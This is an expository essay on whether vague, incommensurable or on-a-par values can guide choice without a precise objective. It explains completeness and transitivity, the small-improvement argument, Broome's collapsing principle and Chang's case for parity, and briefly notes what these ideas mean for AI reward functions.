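# Vague, incommensurable and on-a-par values: can a goal without a precise objective still guide action?

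## What is a precise objective, and how can a goal fall short of one?

A person with the talent for two careers, one in law and one as a clarinettist, compares them and finds that neither is better. The two do not seem equally good either. The philosopher Joseph Raz described this choice in 1986, and it remains a stock example in surveys such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. A score cannot reproduce the person's verdict. With 70 points for law and 65 for music, law is better. With 70 points each, the careers are equal, and a slightly better-paid legal career would have to beat the musical one, which Raz's chooser does not accept. (Philosophers call reasoning from that last reaction the small-improvement argument, and they dispute what it proves.)

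Decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, usually assumes that agents have a precise objective, meaning a standard that, for any two options, either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. Many ordinary goals don't obviously provide such a standard. The goal "have a good career" settles many choices but leaves others open, perhaps because "good" is vague, or perhaps because a career can be good in ways that can't be measured on the same scale. Whether such a goal can still guide action depends on what it lacks compared with a precise objective.

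### Preferences and numbers

To prefer A to B, in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) adopts, is to take A to be more desirable or more worthy of choice than B. The formal theory starts from a weaker relation, written A ≽ B, which holds when the agent considers A at least as good as B. The other attitudes follow from it:

- The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not.
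- The agent is indifferent between A and B when both hold.
- The agent has a preferential gap between A and B when neither holds.

An objective is precise when this relation is complete and transitive. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so there are no gaps. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates with a stamp collector. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has A again but 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

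Completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to rank every pair of options, is more contested. It seems less demanding when the options are investment portfolios than when they are two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements an agent has but does not require a judgement about every pair. An agent often does not need a complete ranking to choose. Someone who prefers one of five objects to all the rest can choose it without ranking the other four.

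For a finite set of options, a numerical ranking can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they are complete and transitive. Such a ranking gives each option one number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. Preferences that match the ranking must be complete because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other. They must be transitive because "at least as large as" is transitive.

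For the other direction, counting is enough. Give each option a score equal to the number of options in the set, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, transitivity guarantees that A is at least as good as everything B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower. If the agent strictly prefers A, its score is higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not. Completeness ensures that every pair falls under one of these cases, so nobody who reads the scores back will find a ranking that the agent does not have. (With infinitely many options the two conditions do not always suffice.)

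The count misrepresents the judgements of Raz's chooser when the options are the clarinet, law, and law with a higher salary. The clarinet and law each score 1, since each is at least as good only as itself. Better-paid law scores 2, since it is also at least as good as law. These scores rank law equal to the clarinet and better-paid law above the clarinet, but the chooser made neither judgement. No other assignment of numbers helps, because the clarinet's number must be higher than, lower than or equal to law's, and the chooser made none of those judgements.

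In *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, the economist Mark Dean (2015) proves a weaker result for preferences that may be incomplete. As long as they contain no cycles like the stamp collector's, some function still gives a higher number to the preferred option in every ranked pair. But the function no longer determines the preferences, because an option may also have a higher number than one the agent never ranked it against.

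The discussion so far treats preference as a kind of judgement. Some economists instead define it by choice, which makes preferences automatically complete, because an agent who must choose always chooses something. Raz's chooser would count as preferring (weakly, at least) whichever career they entered. A drawback, Dean points out, is that if a theorist sees only the single option an agent picks on each occasion, and may treat any two options as tied, then every possible pattern of choices fits a complete preference, namely indifference between all options. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, a view that leaves open whether preferences are complete.

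So far the numbers represent only an order, and decision theorists call them ordinal. They can't be used to weigh risks. Suppose two gambles each offer an even chance between two prizes. The first gamble's prizes score 2 and 4, for an average of 3, and the second's score 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the prizes in the same order but lifts the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

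A cardinal scale removes this arbitrariness by also measuring how much better one option is than another. The standard way to construct one is with lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until they are indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three-quarters, then Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero and the unit are free choices, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once they are fixed, so is every other value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if its preferences over them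 are complete and transitive and meet some further conditions. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances.

A scalar objective is a function that gives each outcome a single number to maximise or minimise. Engineers routinely build such functions. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose planning software adds up weighted penalties relating to safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, and takes the path with the lowest total. The engineers set the weights through test scenarios. On Wang's account, the weights are a practical device, and nobody claims that they express a defensible ethical judgement about risk. Yet they fix a trade-off between comfort and safety for every pair of paths, including pairs about which no one involved has a view. This is why Wang says that a single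 reward or loss function (the number that a learning system works to raise or lower) presupposes completeness.

### Vague, incommensurable, incomparable, on a par

"Vague", "incommensurable" and "on a par" mostly describe how options relate in value, whatever anyone thinks of them, while preferences belong to agents. The logic is much the same for both. Comparisons of value also have to be made in some respect, such as beauty or price. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls this respect the covering consideration and observes that two paintings might be incomparable in beauty but comparable in market value.

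A word is vague when it has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but for others it is indeterminate whether they are bald, meaning it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. Counting their hairs would not settle the question. A vague word can make comparisons indeterminate too. "Happy" is plausibly vague, so it may be indeterminate whether Mary is happier than John, less happy, or exactly as happy.

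Two options are incommensurable when it is false that either is better and false that they are equally good. Raz's two careers are an example, if his chooser is right about them. When a comparison is vague, it is unsettled whether one option is better than, worse than or as good as the other.

Incomparability is a stronger claim. On Chang's definition in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, two options are incomparable when no positive value relation of any basic kind holds between them in the relevant respect. "Better than" is a positive relation because it specifies how two things stand to each other, which "not better than" does not. The two paintings would be incomparable in beauty if only negative relations held between them in that respect.

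Incommensurable options may still be comparable, because there may be positive relations other than better, worse and equal. Chang argues that there is a fourth, which she calls being on a par. Her view can be illustrated by comparing Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that "equally creative" sounds wrong too, but on her view they are still comparable because they are on a par. If better, worse and equal are the only positive relations, then parity never occurs and "incommensurable" and "incomparable" apply to the same pairs.

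Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different ways. Raz used it interchangeably with "incomparable". In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays, Chang proposed reserving it for things that no common unit can measure. This sense goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that the side and the diagonal of a square cannot both be expressed in whole numbers or their ratios. Chang noted that things can be ranked without a common unit, since one act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units. By 2013 she had distinguished six uses of the word, including that two values cannot both be fully achieved and that a gain in one cannot make up for a loss in the other.

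From here on, "incommensurable" means neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. "Incomparable" and "on a par" have Chang's meanings. Where the point is that values lack a shared unit, the term will be "no common unit".

### Ignorance, indifference and conflicting criteria

A preferential gap is easy to mistake for other causes of hesitation, most obviously ignorance. Someone who wants money and has to take one of two sealed envelopes may have no idea which to pick, but their ranking of the possible contents is complete, and they would have no difficulty choosing once the envelopes were opened. People can also be ignorant of their own preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes cases where incompleteness is only apparent, because introspection or further thought would uncover an existing ranking. It contrasts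 these with cases that further thought may never settle, such as a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

Chang's *Hard Choices* tries to separate a gap from ignorance with a case in which there is almost nothing left to find out. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and all that matters is which tastes better to you right now. Your own judgement is about as good as evidence gets on that question, yet you might still judge that neither tastes better and that they are not equally tasty. Wang makes the same point with an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying at home with his mother. Even if the student had known exactly what he would contribute to the war and how she would fare without him, he might not have known how to weigh one against the other. Some philosophers,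 a minority by Wang's count, reply that such cases involve only ignorance, because there is a right ranking and the student cannot see it. They accept that a gap would be different from ignorance but deny that these examples contain one.

A person who is indifferent between two options judges them equally good, so a small improvement to either one settles the choice. Someone choosing between two identical bowls of ice cream, for example, will prefer whichever bowl gets an extra spoonful. A person with a gap between two options has not judged them equally good, and a small improvement to one may not settle the choice. Indifference is also transitive for an agent with transitive preferences, so an agent who is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is indifferent between A and C. Gaps are not transitive in this way. Raz's chooser has a gap between law and the clarinet, and another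 between the clarinet and better-paid law, but prefers better-paid law to law. Anyone who treats both gaps as indifference must either give up transitivity or conclude that the higher salary is worth nothing.

Conflict between criteria is also a separate matter, because it concerns the standards and not the options. Preventing an atrocity does better on lives saved and eating a piece of cake does better on pleasure, but nobody finds the choice between them hard. Wang uses a case of this kind, with the Holocaust as the atrocity, against the idea that software could detect hard choices by looking for Pareto-optimal options, meaning options on which no available alternative improves in one respect without a loss in another. Both options in the example are Pareto-optimal, even though preventing the Holocaust is overwhelmingly better.

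The same holds in less lopsided cases. Wang describes a study in which Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donor livers in the United States. One ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. That is a precise objective, because the formula gives a single ranking whenever a liver arrives. The goal behind it, to save lives and treat regions fairly without moving organs too far, is less precise, and many formulas fit it. The simulations were enough to rule out any policy if another did at least as well on every count and better on at least one. Among the rest, a gain on one count meant a loss on another, and the researchers left the choice to the people who make transplant policy. The chart of trade-offs would look the same whether those people found one of the remaining policies clearly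 best, were indifferent between two of them, or had a gap.

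## Are there really options that cannot be ranked?

Philosophers test whether two options cannot be ranked by slightly improving one of them. If the options were equally good, the improved one would now be better, but if they cannot be ranked, a small improvement need not settle the choice. Many philosophers think the test shows that some options cannot be ranked, either by people's preferences or by their actual value. Critics mostly accept the reactions people report but explain them in other ways.

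### The small-improvement argument

In *Hard Choices*, Chang runs the test on her lemon sorbet and apple pie. Add a dollop of whipped cream to the pie. It now tastes better than it did, but you may find that it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. Step by step:

1. The pie is neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream is better than the pie.
3. The pie with cream is not better than the sorbet.
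4. So the pie and the sorbet are not equally good. (If they were, the sorbet could take the pie's place in premise 2. The pie with cream would then be better than the sorbet, which contradicts premise 3.)
5. So the pie is not better than, worse than or equal to the sorbet.

Chang named the argument, but it is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Savage only wanted to tell preference from indifference by observing people's choices. Ronald de Sousa used the idea to argue against completeness in 1974. He described a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent, she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. Raz applied the same reasoning to value in his example of two careers.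 Derek Parfit applied it to a literary prize. In his example, the Second Poet is slightly better than the First, and neither the First Poet nor the Novelist is worse than the other, yet the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist.

Chang adds that the improvement must be in the respect being compared. If the question is which dessert is tastier, putting a dollar under one of the plates doesn't count as an improvement.

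### Giving up transitivity instead

Besides logic, step 4 relies on the principle that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is exactly as good as a third, then the first is better than the third. This principle follows from transitivity, and Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that anyone willing to drop it can keep completeness and the three premises, and reject transitivity instead. If completeness holds, premise 1 implies that the pie and the sorbet are equally good. The pie with cream is then better than the pie, which is exactly as good as the sorbet, but the pie with cream isn't better than the sorbet, so transitivity fails. The example shows only that the three premises, completeness and the principle can't all be true, and Raleigh thinks the main task is deciding which to give up.

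van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much transitivity the argument needs. For any three options in this pattern, it is valid if and only if the principle holds among those three. They also show that the change need not be an improvement. In one of their examples a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and prefers the second to a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but has no preference between the opera and the first concert. Here the argument needs indifference to be transitive.

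A weaker condition is enough to show that the ranking of the three options has a gap, though not where the gap is. It forbids any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next and the last is strictly better than the first. Someone who ranks the sorbet equal to both the pie and the pie with cream breaks this condition, because the pie is at least as good as the sorbet, the sorbet is at least as good as the pie with cream, and the pie with cream is better than the pie. Van Hees and colleagues observe that this person can still choose sensibly from the whole menu, because nothing on it is better than the pie with cream.

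One-to-one trades are riskier. This person would not object to swapping the pie with cream for the sorbet, or the sorbet for the plain pie, and would then pay to get the cream back. This resembles the stamp collector's trouble, but a tie only permits a swap, and an agent with gaps could make the same swaps. Raleigh also notes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they are a poor guide when the two conflict. He weakly favours the view that transitivity is more central to choosing rationally. Another reason to favour transitivity is that, without it, learning that the sorbet is exactly as good as the pie would tell you nothing about how the sorbet compares with things better than the pie, and it is hard to see what "exactly as good" would then mean. The more threatening objections question the judgements rather than transitivity.

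### Perhaps one is better and nobody can tell

Premises 1 and 3 both state that something is not better than something else. Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all these judgements together, and should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare. In *Epistemicism and Commensurability*, Forrester (2022) defends the corresponding view of value, that of any two good things, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and any appearance otherwise is due to ignorance.

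Forrester argues that this view leaves less to explain. In a row of pies, each slightly tastier than the last, those at one end may be clearly worse than a particular sorbet and those at the other end clearly better. If there are no gaps, the pies go from worse to better at a single point, which nobody can locate. A believer in gaps needs two boundaries, one where the pies stop being worse and another where they start being better, and has to explain why each falls where it does. Forrester also argues that only ignorance adequately explains how far apparent gaps extend. For instance, people compare similar things more finely, so ignorance would explain why a sorbet seems hard to rank against a wide range of pies while two apple pies seldom seem hard to rank against each other.

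Chang's main answer relies on your authority over your own tastes. She allows for a margin of error, but writes that if one dollop of cream falls within it, you can use two and a pinch of cinnamon. However, the margin may be much narrower for comparing two pies than for comparing a pie with a sorbet. Enough cream to make the pie definitely tastier than before could still leave it unclear whether the pie is tastier than the sorbet. Someone whose tastes rank every pair of desserts, but who senses that ranking imprecisely, would then report exactly what Chang's diner reports.

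Chang has another answer, which does not depend on authority. Deciding what to do requires practical certainty, which can fall short of knowledge. Someone on the way to work who is fairly sure the kitchen lights are off need not go back to check, but a parent wondering whether a baby is in a parked car needs to be far surer. Chang holds that a person can likewise be certain enough that neither of two options is better and that they are not equal. This seems right about when to stop deliberating, but it doesn't show that the person's belief about the options is true.

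Still, the epistemic view implies that one of the desserts must be tastier to you, or the two must match exactly, even if no amount of further tasting would reveal which. That is hard to believe about taste, though easier to believe about careers, where much of how each would turn out is hidden. It matters in practice whether a ranking exists, because a person who merely doesn't know the ranking has reason to keep looking for evidence, while a person whose options have no ranking may not.

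### Perhaps the comparison is only indeterminate

Wasserman, Johan Gustafsson and others reply that it may be indeterminate which of the three ordinary relations holds, in which case there is neither a hidden fact nor a gap. An invented scale shows how this would undermine the argument. Suppose the sorbet scores 10 points and cream adds 1 point to the pie. Suppose also that "tasty" is vague about how much warmth and comfort count against freshness, so that reasonable ways of making it precise score the pie without cream anywhere from 8 to 12.

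If the pie scores 8, it is worse than the sorbet and premise 1 is false. If it scores 12, it is better and premise 1 is also false. If it scores exactly 10, premise 1 is true, but the pie with cream scores 11 and premise 3 is false. No precise meaning of "tasty" makes all the premises true together. Yet no premise is false on every scoring, and each sounds acceptable to someone who hears "not better" as "not definitely better". Heard that way, the premises support only the conclusion that the pie is neither definitely better than the sorbet, nor definitely worse, nor definitely equal. Nicolas Espinoza makes this objection in *The small improvement argument* (2008), arguing that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy.

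Gustafsson and Espinoza also objected that the argument's two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. In *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), Erik Carlson replies that changing one premise removes the conflict. That change does not address the worry about indeterminacy.

Chang answers that worry by arguing that hard choices don't feel like borderline cases. Someone willing to call a borderline man bald is just as willing to call him not bald, and can settle the matter by stipulation. Someone choosing between two careers is inclined to say that neither is better, but not equally inclined to say that one of them is, and a stipulation would leave them still wondering which to take. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, are unpersuaded. They imagine a long series of careers that alternates between music and law and gets better and better. They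 argue that people's reluctance to call either of two neighbouring careers better feels no different from their reluctance to say that one is good and the other is not, which is plainly due to vagueness.

Their reply shows that the feeling is weak evidence against indeterminacy, but not that indeterminacy fully explains the cases. Broome argues separately that vagueness excludes gaps, and Chang that the options are on a par. The small-improvement argument can't rule out vagueness by itself.

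### The case from language

Dorr and colleagues have a more ambitious aim. They argue that the logic of comparative words excludes gaps whatever the adjective, whether "good", "funny" or "healthy". Their principle is that if each of two things is at least as good as itself, then one of them is at least as good as the other. (The condition is there to set aside cases such as the height of the square root of two.)

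Part of their evidence is how people reason. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" sounds plainly valid, but if the papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Someone who believes in incomparability might reply that anyone who compares two papers already assumes they are comparable. If so, a teacher who says that Taylor will get only an A− even if her paper is as good as Kyle's should be assuming it too, just as a remark about what will happen even if Sue stops smoking assumes that she smokes. But nobody will object to the teacher that the papers might not be comparable.

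A second argument begins with another natural inference, that if one career is good and another is not, the first is better. Take two clarinet careers that differ by $10 a year. If Raz's reaction is right, some law career cannot be ranked against either. Now suppose the better-paid clarinet career is good and the other is not.

- If the law career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career.
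- If the law career is not good, the better-paid clarinet career is better than it.

In each case one of the gaps disappears. So where there are gaps, a $10 pay cut can never turn a good career into one that isn't good. If there are gaps all along the scale, no series of $10 cuts can do so either, and every career is good or none is. A defender of gaps could reply that there are none around the border of "good". But the same reasoning then applies to "very good" and "extremely good", until gaps remain only in narrow and rather arbitrary windows.

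Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer this second line of argument against gaps. The natural step to resist is the inference that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Suppose a career counts as good when it is at least as good as some benchmark, say a decent career in law. A clarinet career that can't be ranked against the benchmark is then not good, even though the benchmark is not better. The inference fails wherever there are such gaps, but it seems safe because so many comparisons have none. However, a career in music would then fail to be good merely because it can't be ranked against a lawyer's, and Dorr and colleagues find it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good.

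Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl explain the reactions behind the small-improvement argument partly by vagueness and partly by loose talk. A hiring committee may call two CVs equally good, and it would be pedantic to object that, if so, one more term of teaching would have put one candidate ahead. In a companion paper, they draw further controversial conclusions from their principle and grant that opponents may treat these as extra reasons to reject it. Even if the principle is true, it doesn't give anyone a usable ranking. "Better career" is still vague on their view, so Raz's chooser has no definite verdict to act on.

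### Plural values and friendship

Philosophers once argued that some options cannot be ranked mainly by appealing to the nature of particular values. The simplest argument starts from pluralism, the view (associated with Isaiah Berlin) that there are several basic values. Pluralism alone doesn't show that options cannot be ranked, since a large gain in one value can clearly outweigh a trivial gain in another. Pluralism isn't needed either, because if pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, as John Stuart Mill thought, two of them might be impossible to rank even if pleasure were the only value.

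Raz argued that some relationships depend on a refusal to compare. If someone offered you a large sum to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably be indignant. Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion includes judging that companionship and money are incommensurable. He does not say that companionship is worth more. If it were, people who took the money would be acting against reason. On his view, they have chosen a life that may be fulfilling but has no place for this kind of companionship.

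Chang objects that this makes incommensurability relative to the social conventions a person takes part in. Also, even if marriage requires spouses to believe that companionship and money can't be compared, that belief might be false. Their behaviour doesn't settle the question, because someone who refuses every offer because they think the two can't be compared acts just like someone who ranks companionship above any sum.

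Elizabeth Anderson holds that a thing is good, roughly, if it is rational to value it, and that a comparison of overall value is neither true nor false if it serves no practical purpose. She thinks it would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying" to rank every work of art, and that a free Sunday afternoon is better left to whim. In her view, a person who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ask what she owes her mother and her friend, without working out which is worth more.

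Chang replies that people do sometimes have to compare such goods (a museum may have money for only one painting) and that few choices should be left to whim. She answers the case of the mother and the friend by arguing that two things can be comparable without sharing a common value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that Anderson's conclusion is closer to indeterminacy than to a gap, since she holds that the comparisons lack a truth value, not that they are false.

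Regret is not good evidence of a gap in the ranking either. James Griffin pointed out that people can miss what they gave up even when the choice was clear. Someone who prefers vanilla and takes two scoops of it over one of chocolate may still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* examines cases in which even a huge improvement to one option does not make it better than the other. These cases may be better evidence, because a large enough improvement should settle the ranking if the only obstacle is a margin of error or a vague boundary.

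### What people say and choose

Most of these arguments rest on philosophers' own reactions. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) used written scenarios to test whether other people share those reactions. They distinguish hard cases, such as a career in law against one in art, from easy cases, such as jobs at two equally appealing law firms. Two extra holidays should settle the choice between the firms but not the choice between law and art. Participants treated the two kinds of case differently, and in the hard cases a significant majority gave answers that the researchers describe as violating transitivity.

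The condition the participants broke is that if law with extra holidays is better than law, and art is not better than law, then law with extra holidays is better than art. Anyone with a gap breaks it, even if their preferences are otherwise consistent, so the finding isn't evidence of cycles like the stamp collector's. It also doesn't prove that the participants had gaps, because people who thought one career was better but weren't sure which could give the same answers, and so could people who tied art with both versions of law. Messerli and Reuter count their results against Regan, but he was describing what a fully rational person would judge, and a survey of what people actually judge doesn't refute that claim.

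They also tried to find out whether people see the options in hard cases as strictly incomparable or as roughly comparable. The researchers reason that if people can't compare law and art at all, extra holidays can lead them to choose law only because they want the holidays, so people who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. If people do compare the careers roughly, how much they care about holidays should make little difference. On this test, participants did not treat the options in some hard cases as incomparable. But the reasoning is questionable, because a person who compares the careers roughly, or is merely unsure which is better, should also need fewer holidays the more she values each one.

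In later experiments the same researchers found that most people broke transitivity only when the hard choice was important. Most also thought it appropriate to use a random procedure even in hard cases, though many philosophers had denied that it was. The effect of importance suggests that some of the answers may reflect caution. Higher stakes give people more reason to doubt their judgement, but it is less clear why they would make it impossible to rank options that could be ranked before.

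People's choices also offer evidence. Van Hees and colleagues mention an effect, first observed by Huber and colleagues in 1982, in which adding a slightly worse version of one option to a menu makes people more likely to choose the original over its rival. A person who firmly ranked the two would have no reason to be swayed. Someone who had no ranking of them might rely on the one clear comparison available, but so might someone who was indifferent or in doubt.

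Letting people pay a little to postpone a choice would help rule out indifference, since an indifferent person would do better to keep the money. It would not rule out doubt, because a person who suspects that she has a ranking may pay for time to discover it. A free coin toss is even less informative, since people with ties, gaps or doubts might all accept it. To separate a gap from doubt, an experiment would need options that the subject has almost nothing left to learn about, such as two desserts she has just tasted.

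## Are hard comparisons cases of vagueness or of parity?

Suppose someone has just tasted the sorbet and the pie, has nothing left to learn about either, and still can't say which is tastier. John Broome thinks this is because "tastier" is vague, so it is neither true nor false that the sorbet is tastier, and the same goes for the pie. Chang thinks the desserts are on a par, so it is false that either is tastier and also false that they are equally tasty. Broome has an argument that would rule out Chang's view and every other view on which two options can definitely lack a ranking.

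### Broome's argument from vague edges

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, ranks versions of one option from best to worst and compares each with a fixed alternative. In one example, he ranks churches by impressiveness, from St Peter's down to a gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey, and compares each with Stonehenge. He thinks St Peter's is more impressive than Stonehenge and Stonehenge is more impressive than the chapel, but that the comparison has no determinate answer for some churches in between, such as Salisbury Cathedral.

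Elson restates the argument with salaries in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*. A philosophy job is clearly better than a banking job that pays $10,000 a year and clearly worse than one that pays $1 million. Suppose many of the banking jobs in between are incommensurable with the philosophy job. The argument is the same whether they are on a par with it or incomparable with it. Broome argues that such a zone cannot have vague edges, even though it is hard to believe there is an exact salary below which the banking job stops being better.

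He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, which he takes to hold for every comparative, including "redder" and "more impressive" as well as "better". For any adjective F and any things x and y:

*If it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then x is more F than y.*

A borderline claim counts as "not false" here. The principle therefore forbids lopsided vagueness, where one thing is borderline better than another but definitely not worse. Now take a banking job near the upper edge of the zone, say one that pays $400,000, and suppose that the edge is vague at that point:

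1. It is unsettled whether this job is better than the philosophy job or incommensurable with it.
2. Either way, the philosophy job is not better, so it is false that the philosophy job is better.
3. Since it is unsettled whether the banking job is better, it is not false that the banking job is better.
4. By the collapsing principle, the banking job is better.
5. So the matter was not unsettled, which contradicts step 1.

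The same reasoning works for every salary near the upper edge and, with the jobs swapped, for every salary near the lower one. If there is a zone of incommensurable jobs, its edges must be sharp, so at some salary losing a dollar would turn a better job into an incommensurable one. Broome doesn't believe in such edges because nobody could detect them. He concludes that the whole zone is vague. For each job in it, it is neither true nor false that the banking job is better, and neither true nor false that the philosophy job is. The collapsing principle allows this because neither claim is false.

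Broome finds it obvious that if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better. He compares this to weighing, where scales need only tip very slightly for one object to be heavier. He also imagines that Canberra, which names its suburbs after great Australians, must name each new one after the greatest who does not yet have a suburb. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is. Exe should then plainly get the suburb, without a coin toss, and Broome thinks this could not be so plain unless Exe were greater.

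However, there is another explanation of why we should plainly choose Exe. Wye is definitely not greater, so choosing Exe can't mean passing over a greater Australian, whereas choosing Wye might. That is a good reason to choose Exe even if it is only borderline true that Exe is greater.

The principle is awkward for Broome too, because it gives his vague zone a sharp boundary, where "the banking job is better" stops being true. He admits he finds this hard to believe, but defends it as "the lesser of two evils". On his view the claim goes only from true to not true at the boundary, rather than from true to false as on the rival view.

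### The balding cavalier

Erik Carlson objected with an example of two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are evenly matched except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. Beth is definitely not the better philosopher. But it may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes anyone a better philosopher, and if so, it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth. This is the lopsided vagueness that the principle forbids. Broome replied that he sees no reason to believe that it can be indeterminate whether a feature matters, which Carlson merely assumes.

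*Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (Gustafsson 2018) presents a variant that avoids that reply. Two prospective cavaliers are alike in every relevant respect, except that one is definitely not bald and the other is a borderline case. For superficial reasons, baldness definitely counts against a cavalier. The balding man is not the better cavalier. Whether his rival is better depends on whether the balding man is bald. Since that is indeterminate, it should also be indeterminate whether the rival is better, but the collapsing principle implies that the rival definitely is. The rival's having more hair doesn't support the principle's verdict, because only baldness counts in this example. The story seems coherent, which makes it a strong counterexample to the principle.

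In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) try to repair the argument with a weaker principle, which they argue is immune to counterexamples of this type and at least as intuitive as Broome's. For illustration, the simplest way to weaken Broome's principle would be to have it conclude only that x is at least as F as y. The cavalier with hair is at least as good as the balding one, so the counterexample disappears. But the $400,000 banking job would also have to be at least as good as the philosophy job, so the two could not be incommensurable, and vague edges would still be impossible.

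Someone who believes in incommensurable options could also reject this version. However one makes "bald" precise, the cavalier with hair is either better or equal, so he is at least as good. But the banking job is either better or incommensurable, and an incommensurable job is not at least as good. The verdict about the cavaliers therefore does not support the verdict about the jobs.

One can hold that hard comparisons are vague without relying on a collapsing principle. Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, rejected Broome's argument but still concluded that one of the three ordinary relations holds in every hard case, although sometimes nobody knows which and sometimes it is indeterminate which. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons. Everyone already accepts that words like "good" are vague,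 so if vagueness explains the cases, there is no need for a fourth relation. This seems a better argument than Broome's because it does not try to prove parity impossible, and it can be answered only by identifying a feature of hard comparisons that vagueness leaves unexplained.

### The chaining argument

To establish parity, Chang has to show that two options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She uses the small-improvement argument to rule out the three ordinary relations. She uses a separate chaining argument to show that the options are comparable, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

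A series of imagined sculptors starts with Michelangelo, and each is slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. The sculptor just before him differs from him only slightly, and only in how good a sculptor he is. Chang holds that between two very different things "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability", so this sculptor is comparable with Mozart too. Repeating the step back up the series leads to the conclusion that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart. If neither of them is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

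In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson objects that this reasoning closely resembles a sorites, the ancient puzzle about heaps. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking away one grain never stops it being a heap, so by repetition a single grain is a heap. Each step seems harmless because "heap" is vague and nobody can point to the grain that makes the difference. If "comparable with Mozart" is vague too, each step up the series of sculptors would seem just as harmless, even if sculptors near the top were incomparable with Mozart.

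A defender of parity can reply that we know a single grain is not a heap, so we know the heap argument goes wrong somewhere, whereas we don't know in advance that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. This is true, but it only shows that the conclusion that they are comparable might be correct. Someone who reasons grain by grain that nine thousand grains make a heap because ten thousand do also reaches a true conclusion, but that doesn't make the reasoning any better.

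A more promising reply is that the principle about small differences is appealing independently of vagueness. It would be odd if Mozart could be compared with one sculptor but not with another who is only very slightly better with marble. But parity also involves changes through small differences, because Mozart is more creative than the bad sculptors and on a par with Michelangelo, so somewhere in the series "Mozart is more creative" must change to "they are on a par". Chang could say that losing comparability is a much bigger change than moving from better to on a par. Perhaps it is, but if vagueness can make one change gradual, it is not clear why it couldn't do the same for the other.

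Chang has another reason to think that hard choices involve comparable options. In *Hard Choices* she argues that the right response to a choice depends on how the options relate. If one is better, you choose it. If they are equal, you may pick either, for instance by flipping a coin. If they are incomparable, she thinks you can only "plump" for one, which is not an exercise of reason. But people do exercise reason when they choose careers and places to live, so she concludes that these options must be comparable.

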